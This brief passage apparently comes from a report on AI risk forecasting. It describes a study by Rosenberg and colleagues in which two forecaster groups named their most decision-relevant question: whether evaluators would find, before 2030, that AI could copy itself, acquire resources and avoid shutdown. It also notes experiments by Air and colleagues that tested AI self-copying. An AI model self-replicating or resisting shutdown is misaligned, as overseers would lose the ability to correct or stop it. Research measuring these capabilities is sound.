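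Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups which discovery would bring their estimates closest together. The most useful was learning whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The experiments by Air and colleagues tested copying, but not whether the copies could avoid being shut down.
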